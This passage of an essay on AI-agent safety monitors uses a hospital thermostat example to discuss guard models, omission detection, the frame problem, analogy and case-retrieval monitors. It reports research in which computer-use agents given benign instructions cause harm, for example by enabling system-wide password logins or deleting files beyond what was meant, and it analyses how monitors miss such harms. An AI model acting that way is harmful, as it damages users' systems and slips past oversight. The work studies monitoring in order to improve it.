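| AgentDoG 1.5 (guard model) | 1.77% | 26.67% | 17.50% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.52% | 85.83% | 10.83% |

By the researchers' main measure, shown in the first column, even the best existing model missed more than half of the omissions. The general models look much better when a monitor only has to raise an alarm, which is an easier task. Claude Opus 4.8 listed at least one omission in 93% of the trajectories that had any, but it also raised a false alarm in about a fifth of the others. Treating each answer as a yes or no gives it an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.88 for ObligationGuard and 0.56 for Qwen3Guard. These figures are somewhat generous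 because an alarm counts even if the model named the wrong omission.

The existing guard models did badly partly because nobody had trained them to list missing actions. Their low scores show that training a model on forbidden actions doesn't automatically teach it to spot omissions. ObligationGuard is evidence that guard models can learn to do this. The researchers made it by fine-tuning a small general model on 40,000 synthetic trajectories, which raised the model's recall from 15.34% to 57.52%.

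Omissions early in a task were harder to find. Across five general models, average recall was 42.82% when at most four actions followed the first omission and 25.48% when more than sixteen did. In a further test on 186 SusVibes tasks, the share with working and secure code rose from 6.5% to 15.1% when an agent was shown ObligationGuard's list before it finished.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the training data, drafted the answer key and judged whether the models' answers matched it, so ObligationGuard may have learned to reproduce that model's judgements about what counts as an obligation. Human reviewers checked the answer key and agreed with 95% of a sample of 400 of the model's matching decisions. The larger limitation is that all the tasks are about software, and most of the omissions involve exposed data, unauthorised access, tampering or forged identities. ObligationGuard is therefore another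 useful special-purpose monitor, but these results don't show whether it could detect omissions in other domains, such as a hospital that has stopped flushing its taps.

### Harm from harmless instructions

A module that screens requests looks for bad intentions, but an agent can do damage even when the user has none. *Who Owns This Agent?* gives the example of an agent with a mandate as broad as "resolve all complaints". Taken literally, this permits many actions the operator would never accept.

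In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. They define an unintended behaviour as unsafe behaviour that departs from what the user wanted and occurs without a harmful request or an attacker. The definition includes harmless-looking steps that together produce an unsafe result, but excludes simple slips such as clicking the wrong button. In one case, an agent was asked to set up a restricted account for remote access. It enabled password logins for the whole system, which weakened the security the user was trying to improve.

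The researchers took ordinary tasks that had produced no harm in repeated runs and searched for realistic, benign rewordings that would lead to harm. They often succeeded. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, an automatic evaluator found harm in up to 72.5% of scenarios involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. It rated the harm as high or critical in about one scenario in ten. With OpenAI's Operator, the rates of harm were 81.6% and 67.8%.

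These figures don't show how often ordinary requests cause harm, because the researchers were searching for failures. The evaluator also overreported harm, as human reviewers confirmed only 79.5% of the reported cases they checked. On the 30 scenarios where Haiku had caused the worst harm, the reviewers confirmed that the more capable Claude 4.5 Opus caused harm in up to 60% of the operating-system scenarios and 80% of the others. All of these agents are now at least a generation old, but an early check of Claude 4.6 Opus on similarly severe scenarios still reported harm in 80% of the operating-system scenarios and 70% of the others.

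The harmful wordings also caused harm with other agents. The researchers gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven other agents, three times each, and between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. In one common pattern, the user made a vague request to clean up files and the agent deleted too much. The user did not state a limit because another person would have understood it.

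Modules that screen requests therefore offer little protection. A module that checks actions has a better chance of catching a harmful deletion, but a clean-up should involve deleting files too, so the module has to work out which files the user would have wanted to keep.

### The hospital's four modules

Each of the hospital's four modules is right to give the 45°C command a low score. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that 0.5 or more stops a command. The scores here are invented, but they are plausible ones for modules that work well:

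| Module | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | 0.03 |
| Fraud | 0.01 |
| Weapons | 0.06 |
| Privacy | 0.01 |

The highest score is 0.06, so the command goes through. Even the sum of all four scores is only 0.11. Better recall within each module's domain would make no difference.

Seeing the whole trajectory wouldn't help these four modules either, since it includes the instruction to save energy. A fifth module that checks for omissions might help, because the agent lowered the temperature without arranging any other protection against *Legionella*. But a module trained like ObligationGuard would probably look for leftover keys and expired sessions instead.

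One of the modules could still stop the command by accident. If each module wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless commands, and is just as likely to flag this one, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of the four flags it. A reviewer would then receive an alert about a suspected cyberattack, find that the login was valid, and approve the change.

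## Why would a monitor need general background knowledge?

Adding a water-safety module would protect the hospital from one danger. The theoretical case for background knowledge, meaning general knowledge of how the world works that nobody supplied for the monitoring task, is that additions of this kind always leave gaps. It depends on the idea of encapsulation, which is a module's lack of access to information outside its own fixed store. The argument has five steps:

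1. Whether an action is harmful depends on its consequences, and any fact about the world can affect those.
2. An encapsulated module can use only its input and its own store.
3. A fixed set of modules therefore has a fixed total store, which leaves out most facts.
4. Some possible action is harmful only because of a fact that the store leaves out.
5. The modules give this action the same scores as they would if it were harmless, because nothing they can read or look up differs between the two cases.

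The argument shows that such an action exists, but not how often agents take actions like it. Step 3 also applies to any finite system, including a language model or a human reviewer. A general monitor has a much larger store of knowledge and can combine facts from different fields, but it will still miss some harms. The argument therefore supports giving monitors more knowledge without showing that any amount is enough.

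### The facts behind one temperature setting

A monitor needs at least seven facts to recognize that the 45°C command is dangerous. The last column gives the reason each one matters.

| Fact | Where it comes from | If it were false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The device in the command is the tank that supplies the taps and showers | The hospital's records | The command might concern a sealed heating circuit, whose water nobody breathes in |
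| Water cools on its way to the tap | Heat transfer | The water in the pipes would stay at the upper edge of the best range for growth |
| *Legionella* grows best at 25 to 45°C and does not grow at 60°C | Microbiology | The new setting would not favour the bacteria |
| Taps and showers produce droplets that people inhale | Physics of sprays | The bacteria would mostly stay out of the lungs |
| Inhaled *Legionella* can cause severe pneumonia | Medicine | It would be one more harmless water bacterium |
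| Many patients are elderly or have weak immune systems | Hospital care | Fewer people would fall seriously ill |
| Nobody disinfects the water in another way | Maintenance records | The lower temperature might be acceptable |

Each of these facts is familiar to people who work in the relevant field, but no single field covers them all. Suppose the hospital had excellent modules for plumbing, microbiology and medicine. When checking the command, the plumbing module would find no leak, the microbiology module no organism, and the medical module no patient. Together the modules might contain every general fact in the table, but none of them would combine those facts.

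Designers can't write a monitoring module for every combination of fields of knowledge. Fifty fields form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and more than 2.1 million groups of five. Most of these combinations never produce a special danger, but designers would have to know in advance which ones do.

The first and last facts are about this particular building, so no textbook contains them. A monitor with unlimited general knowledge would still need access to the hospital's records.

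### Fodor's argument about the mind

Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about human thought in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), he compared a mental module to "a special-purpose computer with a proprietary database". His examples came mainly from perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. The visual system evidently has no access to the measurement. For the same reason, people blink when a trusted friend jabs a finger towards their eyes.

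Fodor thought this arrangement was sensible. An encapsulated system can be fast because it has little to consult, and an animal would be in danger if its wishes changed what it saw. Some monitors benefit in the same way. For example, ChemCrow's fixed check for listed chemicals works no matter how good the agent's reasons for wanting the chemical sound.

Thinking, on Fodor's account, is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his reasoning in numbered steps, which come down to this:

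- The mind's central systems settle what a person believes, a process that Fodor calls belief fixation.
- Belief fixation is isotropic and Quinean.
- An encapsulated system cannot carry out a process with either property.
- Modules are encapsulated, so the central systems are not modules.

"Isotropic" means that anything a person knows may be relevant to any other question. Fodor's example was that "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only someone could find the connection. "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, means that the support for a belief depends on the whole body of beliefs. For instance, scientists prefer plausible theories, and can judge plausibility only against everything else they accept.

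The first step of the argument about monitors is to apply isotropy to harm, which means that any fact could be relevant to whether an action is harmful. The Quinean property adds a further difficulty, because how well the evidence supports an explanation depends on everything else the monitor believes. Suppose a monitor receives a reading of 45°C from the tank. The agent may have lowered the setting, the sensor may be faulty, or a plumber may have drained and refilled the tank an hour ago. No single fact decides between these explanations, so the monitor has to judge which one fits best with everything else it has learned about the building.

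Fodor was describing minds, so his argument applies to monitors only if judging harm is enough like forming a belief. It seems to be in unanticipated domains, but often isn't in listed ones. For example, recognising a recipe for a nerve agent takes a good deal of chemistry and not much else, so a module can do it well, for roughly the same reason that the visual system can judge shapes well.

One can resist isotropy, the idea that any fact may be relevant to any other, by questioning the view of the world behind it. *Contra Isotropy*, a study of how listeners select relevant assumptions, traces Fodor's position to a picture of the universe as one connected causal system. If the connections are sparse, a reasoner can rule out most facts as irrelevant. This helps somewhat with harm, since some causal path has to lead from the action to the victim. But a monitor still needs to know about plumbing,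 microbiology and medicine to trace the path from a thermostat to a patient's lungs.

### The frame problem and the qualification problem

Fodor connected his argument to a difficulty that AI researchers had run into in the 1960s. When John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in formal logic, they found that they also had to state what each action leaves unchanged. This is the original frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

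The programmer can add "frame axioms", which state facts such as that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N axioms. A building-control system with 200 commands and 1,000 properties would need nearly 200,000. Researchers wanted to replace these axioms with a single default, under which an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. A default has to give way to exceptions, such as moving an object into a pot of paint, but in classical logic new information never cancels an old conclusion. Logicians have more or less solved this version of the problem by developing other systems that allow exceptions.

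The version that interests philosophers is about which beliefs to reconsider after an action. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. It has to update the cup's location but not the teapot's. If a spoon was resting in the cup, it has to update the spoon's location too. Many programs update only what the action is directly about, so they would still record the spoon as being in the cupboard. The bacteria in the hospital's tank are like the spoon. The command is about temperature and energy use, so a program of this kind would assume that the bacteria had not changed.

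Telling the robot to consider only relevant facts isn't enough, because relevance depends on the task. The empty cup matters if the robot is making tea, and the newly exposed shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. Designers could write rules for recognising each task, but those rules would need further rules about which features to look at, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw no end to this regress. Fodor called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

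These philosophical problems are quite different from the one in logic. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considered the connection superficial, and Chow (2013) described six related problems that are all called the frame problem. So neither the technical solution nor the decades of work it took is evidence about whether a monitor can find the facts that matter.

McCarthy also described the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to have its intended effect. To cross a river in a rowing boat, a person needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Anyone can add further conditions, such as a hull without holes.

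Rules for monitors have exceptions. The rule "hot water stored at 60°C is safe" holds only if the thermometer is accurate, the mixing valves work and no disused branch of pipe contains standing water. The rule "hot water stored at 45°C is dangerous" may not hold if the hospital disinfects its water with chlorine dioxide and the dosing pump is working. Designers can write down the main exceptions, but they would need a monitor that can recognise the others the first time they occur.

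### What an agent must know when rules conflict

"Background knowledge" is a vague requirement to build from. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) gives a more specific list for a related problem, in which an autonomous agent's orders, rules and norms conflict in a way nobody foresaw. The list is written at what the AI researcher Allen Newell called the knowledge level, which means it describes what an agent must be able to represent and do, whatever technology the agent uses.

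Designers can often find contradictory rules before an agent is deployed. The paper therefore concentrates on rules that are compatible in general but that the agent cannot all satisfy in a particular situation, perhaps because it lacks time or information.

In one simulation, an autonomous ship protects a shipping lane. Pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the autonomous ship can reach only one in time. Ranking its orders by importance doesn't help, since the same order applies to all four attacks. The researchers compared three strategies over 1,000 runs: going to the nearest attack, going to the merchant with the highest ransom value, and combining the ransom value with the chance of arriving in time. The combined estimate gave the best results.

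The researchers then added a memo from command reporting that merchant ships of all sizes were being fitted with water cannons, which are a fairly effective defence against pirates. Two of the four merchant ships could now protect themselves. When the agent ignored the memo, it sometimes defended a ship that could have managed alone and left another exposed. A monitor reading the agent's commands would see the same order to intercept the pirates whether or not the memo existed. To judge the order, it would need to know what equipment the merchant ships carried. It would also need to judge the source of that information, because a memo from command deserves more trust than a random post on social media.

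In another scenario, a sailor has fallen overboard while the ship is under urgent orders to return to port. A policy that weighed the rescue against the orders sometimes turned the ship back to port after spotting the sailor, which violates a widely held moral duty to rescue a person once found. A policy that never abandoned a sailor it had spotted did almost as well at both rescuing people and reaching port. A monitor that tracked only fuel levels and arrival times would have had little basis for flagging the first policy.

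From these and similar scenarios the researchers derived seven kinds of knowledge. The last column below applies each to the hospital.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | In the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraints and frames | The rules, and whether to treat each as a duty or as a cost to weigh | Safe water is a duty, and the energy bill is a cost |
| Expressive preferences | How priorities change with the circumstances | Savings matter less if patients may fall ill |
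| Action affordances | What actions make possible, including outside their usual setting | Insulating the pipes would also save energy |
| Situation model | The current state and what will probably happen next | Patients are using the showers, and the pipes will cool |
| Information quality | How far to trust each source | Somebody calibrated the sensor last month |
| Mitigation utility | Whether a fact or a strategy would help to settle the conflict | The temperature at the tap would help, and the price of gas would not |
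| Conflict structure | What type of conflict it is | A hot tank and safe taps conflict only if there is no mixing valve |

Jones, Wray and Laird compared ten earlier approaches with this list. None covered all seven kinds, and none fully covered mitigation utility or conflict structure.

The researchers reasoned mostly from examples. They did not ask people which decisions they would expect from the ship, and they do not claim that the list is sufficient. They also assumed that the agent has the relevant knowledge available when it decides, and left the search for that knowledge, which is the part of the problem that worried Fodor, to later work. The list is still useful to someone designing a monitor. Their task is easier in one respect, because a monitor can reject a bad command without finding a better one, and so depends less on knowing what else the agent could have done.

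### Can modules share information?

Some philosophers and psychologists reject Fodor's division between modular perception and non-modular thought. Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers defend massive modularity, the view that the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason and plan. If they are right, a set of modules can notice strange new dangers, since people can.

But Carruthers uses a weaker definition of a module than Fodor, whose modules cannot use any outside information while they work. Carruthers requires only that a module cannot use all of that information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that Fodor's argument does not rule out modular thought under the weaker definition. A designer of monitors could make the same change by keeping the modules separate but letting them query each other or a shared store of facts. The argument at the start of this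 section would then apply only to what the shared store leaves out.

The evidence for massive modularity is thin, and one of the main arguments for it is of little use for unanticipated domains. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that natural selection would favour specialised modules because human ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates. Whether or not they are right, their argument gives no reason to expect a module for a harm that is happening for the first time.

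Fodor also asked how a fully modular mind would route each input to the right module, since the system doing the routing would need to be general. The psychologist H. Clark Barrett answered that no such system is needed if every module has access to a common workspace and responds to whatever fits it, as an enzyme binds to molecules of the right shape. Operators can do this with monitors by running every module on every action. This solves the routing problem, but none of the hospital's four modules responds to the 45°C command, because it fits none of them.

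Modules also have to combine information from different domains. Carruthers suggested that language does this in people, because a sentence can join concepts from any domain. A monitoring system could imitate this by having each module write down its findings for a language model to read. The language model would then do the general reasoning, so the system would no longer be a set of special-purpose monitors.

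### Searching without reading everything

The philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out that a system can have access to all its knowledge and consult only a little of it. It therefore doesn't have to search through everything, which would take far too long. For example, a web search for "banana" and "mandolin" finds the pages that mention both, among billions, in a fraction of a second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the hard part comes before the lookup, when the system has to work out that it should look up bananas and mandolins. Fodor made the same complaint about heuristics, rules of thumb that usually find the relevant facts. Calling a method a heuristic doesn't explain how it selects which facts to consult and which to ignore.

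This is a fair objection to a theory of rationality, but an engineer doesn't need a complete solution. For the hospital, a crude heuristic would probably work. A monitor could search for the equipment, the type of building and the new value, with a query like "hospital hot water 45°C", and would soon find guidance on *Legionella*. It could also compare the action with known accidents. Neither heuristic has to be perfect to be useful, since people also miss relevant facts, as they did in Sherbrooke.

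### Does a monitor need to be that rational?

Fodor wanted to explain how people arrive at reasonable beliefs about anything, whereas a monitor only has to catch enough harmful actions. The argument for background knowledge shows that a fixed set of modules will miss some harmful action, but the modules could still catch 99% of them. An operator needs to know how much harm depends on facts the modules don't store, and philosophical argument can't establish how much. A monitor might also be right to flag an action without understanding the danger, for example because the action is hard to undo.

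This objection is strong in domains the designers anticipated. In an unanticipated domain, though, the modules contain few of the relevant facts except by luck, so the misses are likely to be concentrated there.

Fodor expected fast, ill-informed systems to be useful. He argued that perception can tolerate false alarms because avoiding predators matters more than being accurate, and slower, better-informed systems can correct the mistakes afterwards. The hospital's modules make the opposite mistake by raising no alarm about the 45°C command, so a slower system that reviewed only their alarms would never check it. In Fodor's model, by contrast, thought receives everything that perception provides, including the parts that set off no alarm.

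### What large language models change

The debate about the frame problem arose from work on systems that store facts as sentences and draw explicit inferences from them. A large language model has no such list of facts. It learns associations as training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and the input text affects which associations influence its answer, so nobody has to write rules for what is relevant. The words "hospital", "hot water" and "45°C" probably make a mention of *Legionella* more likely because they appear near it in so many documents. This avoids much of the difficulty logic-based systems had, although some philosophers argue that the frame problem arises for neural networks too.

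The argument about modules applies to ChemCrow's fixed checks, which are encapsulated in Fodor's sense, but it applies less clearly to a module built on a language model, which may have learned every general fact in the table about the hospital. If the prompt or fine-tuning directs the model to look only for weapons, though, it may still give the 45°C command a low score. The limit then comes from what the designers direct the model to look for, and changing that is much easier than building a new store of facts.

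Even with a general prompt, a monitor is limited by the information it has. If it reads only "set device 0417 to 45", the text doesn't mention water or patients, so the monitor would have to look up the device before it could connect the command to *Legionella*. It also needs a way to receive facts newer than its training data, such as the memo about water cannons.

For a model that writes out its reasoning, Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking becomes a question of budget, because the model can keep listing possible consequences for as long as the operator is willing to pay. An agent may issue thousands of routine commands a day, so the operator will probably want the monitor to spend little on each. If a command looks routine, the monitor has no reason to analyze it further.

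*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tested how well language models handle the frame problem by presenting it as a written prompt. Such tests can show whether a model reasons well about relevance when it is given a puzzle. A monitor has a harder job because nobody tells it which of the day's commands require that reasoning.

Fodor joked that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it, and called this the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science". A monitor that draws on general knowledge is similarly hard to understand. Nobody can inspect a language model's weights to see which facts it will fail to use, as they could check a list of chemicals for omissions, so developers have to test it on harms that it was not trained to detect.

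## Can analogy carry judgements of harm into new domains?

The hospital's monitor has no rule about hot water, but it may have a record of an accident that happened in the same way. People often recognise a new danger by its likeness to an old one. Fodor saw analogy as the purest case of isotropy because it connects domains that had seemed irrelevant to each other. But any two situations are alike in some respects, so the monitor has to compare them in the relevant ones.

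### Relations and attributes

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) proposed a theory of analogy that much later research builds on. It describes an analogy as a mapping from a familiar domain (the base) to the one a person wants to understand (the target). The mapping depends mostly on relations between objects and hardly at all on the attributes of single objects. For example, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something, regardless of their shapes.

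Gentner's main example compares a hydrogen atom to the solar system. Interpreting it takes four steps:

1. Match the objects, so that the sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to the electron.
2. Discard attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
3. Try to keep relations. The planet revolves around the sun, so the electron revolves around the nucleus.
4. Among the relations, prefer those that belong to a connected system. "More massive than" carries over because it helps to explain which object revolves around which. "Hotter than" explains nothing here, so it stays behind.

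The fourth step is to apply the systematicity principle, which favours relations linked by higher-order relations such as "causes". After matching the objects, a person can infer that other parts of the base's causal system also hold in the target.

Gentner calls a match between things that share attributes but not relations, such as a sunflower and the sun, a mere appearance match, and it explains very little. Gentner and Kurtz (2006) add that a rich match between objects can still outweigh the relations if those relations are shallow.

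### From a food store to a hospital

Suppose the monitor has a record of an agent that switched off a food store's refrigeration to save electricity. The food warmed up, bacteria multiplied in it, and customers who ate it fell ill. The mapping from this case to the hospital is easy to write out.

| Food store | Hospital | Shared role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refrigerators | Water heater | Hold a temperature at which bacteria can't multiply quickly |
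| Food | Stored water | Carries bacteria to people |
| Food-poisoning bacteria | *Legionella* | Multiply within a certain range of temperatures |
| Customers | Patients | Take in the bacteria and fall ill |
| Switching off the refrigerators | Lowering the setting to 45°C | Saves energy and moves the temperature into that range |

The food and the water share few attributes, since the food is cold and solid and the water is hot and liquid. But their relations match well and form a causal chain. In the hospital, the monitor sees only the start of this chain, where an agent changes a temperature to save energy. By projecting the rest of the chain from the food case, it can infer that something may multiply in the water and make patients ill.

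That inference is only a hypothesis. Gentner's rules depend on the structure of the descriptions, not their content, so they would produce the same inference even if it were false. The analogy gives the monitor a reason to check whether hot-water tanks contain bacteria that grow at 45°C and whether patients take them in, but the monitor needs background knowledge to answer those questions.

The analogy also depends heavily on how somebody described the food store. Gentner assumed that relations carry over unchanged. If somebody wrote that the food became dangerous because it got warmer, nothing in the hospital matches, because the water is getting cooler. The monitor might even conclude that cooling keeps bacteria down and that the agent has made the water safer. The mapping works only if somebody wrote that the temperature moved into a range where bacteria multiply, and anyone who writes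 that has already done much of the generalising that the monitor needed the analogy for.

Even a good mapping can mislead:

- Customers swallow the bacteria, so the monitor may infer that the danger is in drinking the water and accept bottled water as a precaution. Patients would still breathe in the spray from the showers.
- Throwing away the spoiled food ends the danger in the store, but raising the temperature did not clear all the taps in Sherbrooke.
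- The same analogy could flag a harmless change to a sealed heating circuit.

The monitor may also have a rival analogy, such as a record of an agent turning down the heating in an empty office without causing harm. That case shares the heater, the lower setting and the lower bill. Systematicity doesn't settle which case to use, because the office case also has a coherent causal explanation. To choose, the monitor must know whether the heat keeps anything in the water under control, which is the fact it originally lacked.

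### Extending a rule by its purpose

Lawyers have a similar problem when a case falls outside the clear meaning of a rule. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called the plain cases the rule's core and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

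A judge can decide a doubtful case by asking what the rule is for. If it protects pedestrians from collisions, it should cover a fast electric scooter but not the toy car. Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart the same year, used the example of a military truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial to show that purpose matters in clear cases too, since the truck is certainly a vehicle but endangers nobody.

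A monitor could extend its own rules by restating them in terms of their purpose. "Keep the food refrigerated" doesn't mention hot water, but if the purpose is to stop bacteria from multiplying in something that people take into their bodies, the rule also covers the hospital's hot-water tank. Gentner would call the restated rule an abstraction, because general terms have replaced the refrigerators and the food.

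The problem is that several purposes usually fit the same rule. "Prevent food poisoning" is too narrow to cover the tank. "Prevent illness" covers the tank but is so broad that it also covers leaving a window open in winter.

### Analogy as arithmetic

Summers Stay (2018), in *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences*, argued that AI systems need analogy to be safe. Engineers can analyse a conveyor belt's possible failures before anyone uses it, but not every situation an autonomous system might meet. The system therefore has to analyse the safety of its own actions.

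In the chapter's example, a boy hits a baseball through a window and his mother says "don't do that again". She could mean that he should never hit a ball with a bat, never hit one towards that window, or never move his arms. To realise that he also shouldn't throw a stick near a lamp, the boy has to pick out the relevant relation, which is that he set something moving unpredictably where it could damage somebody's fragile property.

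A system that stores facts as explicit statements might contain the fact that gasoline causes a fire hazard, yet return nothing when asked what gasoline tends to do. Summers Stay instead proposed representing concepts as vectors learned from the contexts in which words appear. To complete the analogy "A is to B as C is to D", the system calculates D = B + C − A and looks for the concept nearest to the resulting vector.

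In a simplified example, a bear is woods + predator, a hiker is woods + tourist, and a shark is sea + predator. "Bear is to hiker as shark is to what?" then becomes:

(woods + tourist) + (sea + predator) − (woods + predator) = sea + tourist

The nearest concept is a snorkeler, so a system that knew whom bears endanger could work out whom sharks endanger. Vectors can also link facts into chains. For example, if a finger is on a cutting board, and people use knives on cutting boards, the knife could affect the finger. A similar chain might connect a water tank to a patient's lungs.

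Summers Stay acknowledged the method's failures. When asked "blueberry is to blue jay as strawberry is to what?", the system returned mostly birds, but they did not tend to be red, because newspapers rarely discuss strawberries and red birds in similar terms. The vectors closest to "safe" included those for "unsafe", "dangerous" and "hazardous", a serious mistake for a safety system. He suggested correcting this by giving antonyms negative weights.

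The arithmetic also works best for one-to-one relations, while an action can have many consequences. Summers Stay expected a system would have to learn most of what it needs to know about consequences by acting in a safe play environment. He didn't test whether the method detects harm. Psychologists are still interested in the arithmetic, and *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) returns to it.

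### Can language models reason by analogy?

Large language models can take descriptions of whole situations as input, so they could in principle map one accident onto another without explicit vector arithmetic. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the models reason by analogy or repeat patterns from their training data.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu started the argument with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023). They gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem and found that it matched or beat people on most of them. *Response* (2023) objected that these methods could not establish true zero-shot reasoning, the ability to solve a kind of problem without having seen examples of it.

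Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested analogical reasoning with counterfactual problems. In an ordinary letter puzzle, the solver works out what "ijkl" becomes if "abcd" becomes "abce". Lewis and Mitchell set puzzles like this in an alphabet with a shuffled order. People still did well, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) had already found that GPT-4 did consistently worse on counterfactual versions of 11 tasks, although it could still solve some of them.

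Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that the models had trouble counting along the shuffled alphabet, and reported that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when allowed to run code. All of these models are now long outdated.

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives a mixed picture:

- *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) found that models often represent a relation internally but fail to apply it to a new case. When they succeeded with story analogies, their internal representations of the two stories lined up more closely, much as Gentner's theory would suggest.
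- In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025), GPT-4's false analogies came overwhelmingly from surface similarity. For example, a solution could carry over from a story about dolphins to a factory in a port city because both involve the sea.
- *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) found the reverse in a creative task. People tended to borrow how something looked, while models borrowed how it worked. One author scored all 1,400 ideas by hand, so the result needs checking.
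- Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *ARCANA*, tested far analogies, which connect domains that look unalike, by asking models to map real objects and physical phenomena onto grid puzzles. The models did worse than people. Prompting them to reflect on their attempts solved several puzzles that they had failed before.

None of these tasks is much like monitoring. They also tend to supply the base, or a strong hint about it, whereas a monitor starts with only the target. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) treats retrieval, or finding a base in memory, as a separate problem. Experiments show that surface similarity affects which cases people recall, even though people prefer analogies based on relations. Someone thinking about hot water is therefore unlikely to think of the food store.

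*Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) points out that models do not retain what they infer within a single prompt, whereas people can store a relation they have learned by analogy and use it later. A monitoring system can partly compensate by keeping past cases in a separate memory.

### Monitors that look up past cases

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, built a system that gives a language model similar past cases before it judges an agent's behaviour. It needs no fine-tuning and works as follows:

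1. A language model reads each past record and writes short tags for the setting, the type of risk and the agent's behaviour. A second model converts the record and its tags into vectors.
2. A clustering program groups similar records and picks a typical one from each group. The language model then explains why the label that people gave this record, safe or unsafe, is correct.
3. For a new record, the system finds the eight stored cases whose full text is most similar. It ranks these by the similarity of their tags and keeps the best three.
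4. The language model receives those three cases with their explanations, and judges the new record.

The tags are a step towards Gentner's idea, because two records can have similar risks and behaviour even if their wording differs.

The researchers tested ten general models on R-Judge, a set of 564 records of agent behaviour, and on ASSEBench, their own collection of 2,293 records covering 15 types of risk. The memory improved every model's accuracy on every set. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, now an old model, rose from 81.2% to 96.1% on R-Judge, about the same as the average human annotator's.

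A further experiment varied which cases the Gemini model received on R-Judge.

| Past cases in the prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 81.2% |
| Three at random, with explanations | 82.8% |
| The three closest, without explanations | 83.3% |
| Those ranked fourth to sixth, with explanations | 91.3% |
| The three closest, with explanations | 96.1% |

Random cases hardly helped, so the improvement doesn't come simply from showing the model worked examples. The closest cases didn't help much either unless they came with explanations of why their labels were right.

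Luo and colleagues also tested the R-Judge memory on ASSEBench to simulate a new domain. On the safety records, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 86.1%, which is 79% of the gain from a memory built on ASSEBench itself. On the security records, it rose from 72.3% to 85.1%, or 61% of that gain. These results are encouraging, but R-Judge also supplied some of the material for one of the benchmarks behind ASSEBench, and the two share other sources. Some of the "new" cases may therefore have closely resembled cases in the memory.

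Several features of the design would make it hard to find the food store:

- The first search compares full texts, so eight records about thermostats and boilers would probably crowd it out before the system looked at any tags.
- The language model has to name the risk before the search, and its instructions forbid it to use outside knowledge. It might well tag the hospital's command "None Applicable".
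- The clustering program can't give an unusual case a group of its own. Luo and colleagues accept this because they expect isolated cases to be less useful as guides, but a rare accident may be the only precedent for a new kind of harm.

Other systems use similar designs. The judge in *Workerville* (2026) also receives the three closest cases that people have labelled. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), each guard first looks up a similar case and becomes more cautious if that case was high-risk or hard to classify.

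### When the closest case is the wrong one

Harmful and harmless actions can look nearly identical. A command that sends usage statistics to a company's own server can have almost the same text as one that sends stolen data to an attacker. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a memory that reused the verdict on the most similar past action. It was only about 58% accurate on threats of this kind, and requiring a closer match didn't make it reliable.

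Giving the past cases to a language model as evidence worked better. Accuracy rose from 70% to 84% when the system stored a case only after two judges had agreed on it. When the system stored a single judge's verdicts unchecked, accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. Yang worked alone and tested on collections of prepared actions, mostly shell and cloud commands, so the figures may not hold in live use.

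A monitor can also extend a precedent too far, much as a fine-tuned classifier can learn an over-broad rule. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that turns users' reports of mistakes into general rules. A rule that lets coworkers share information, for example, is reasonable for routine coordination but could also let them share a client's insurance details. The guard therefore adds narrower rules where similar cases have opposite labels.

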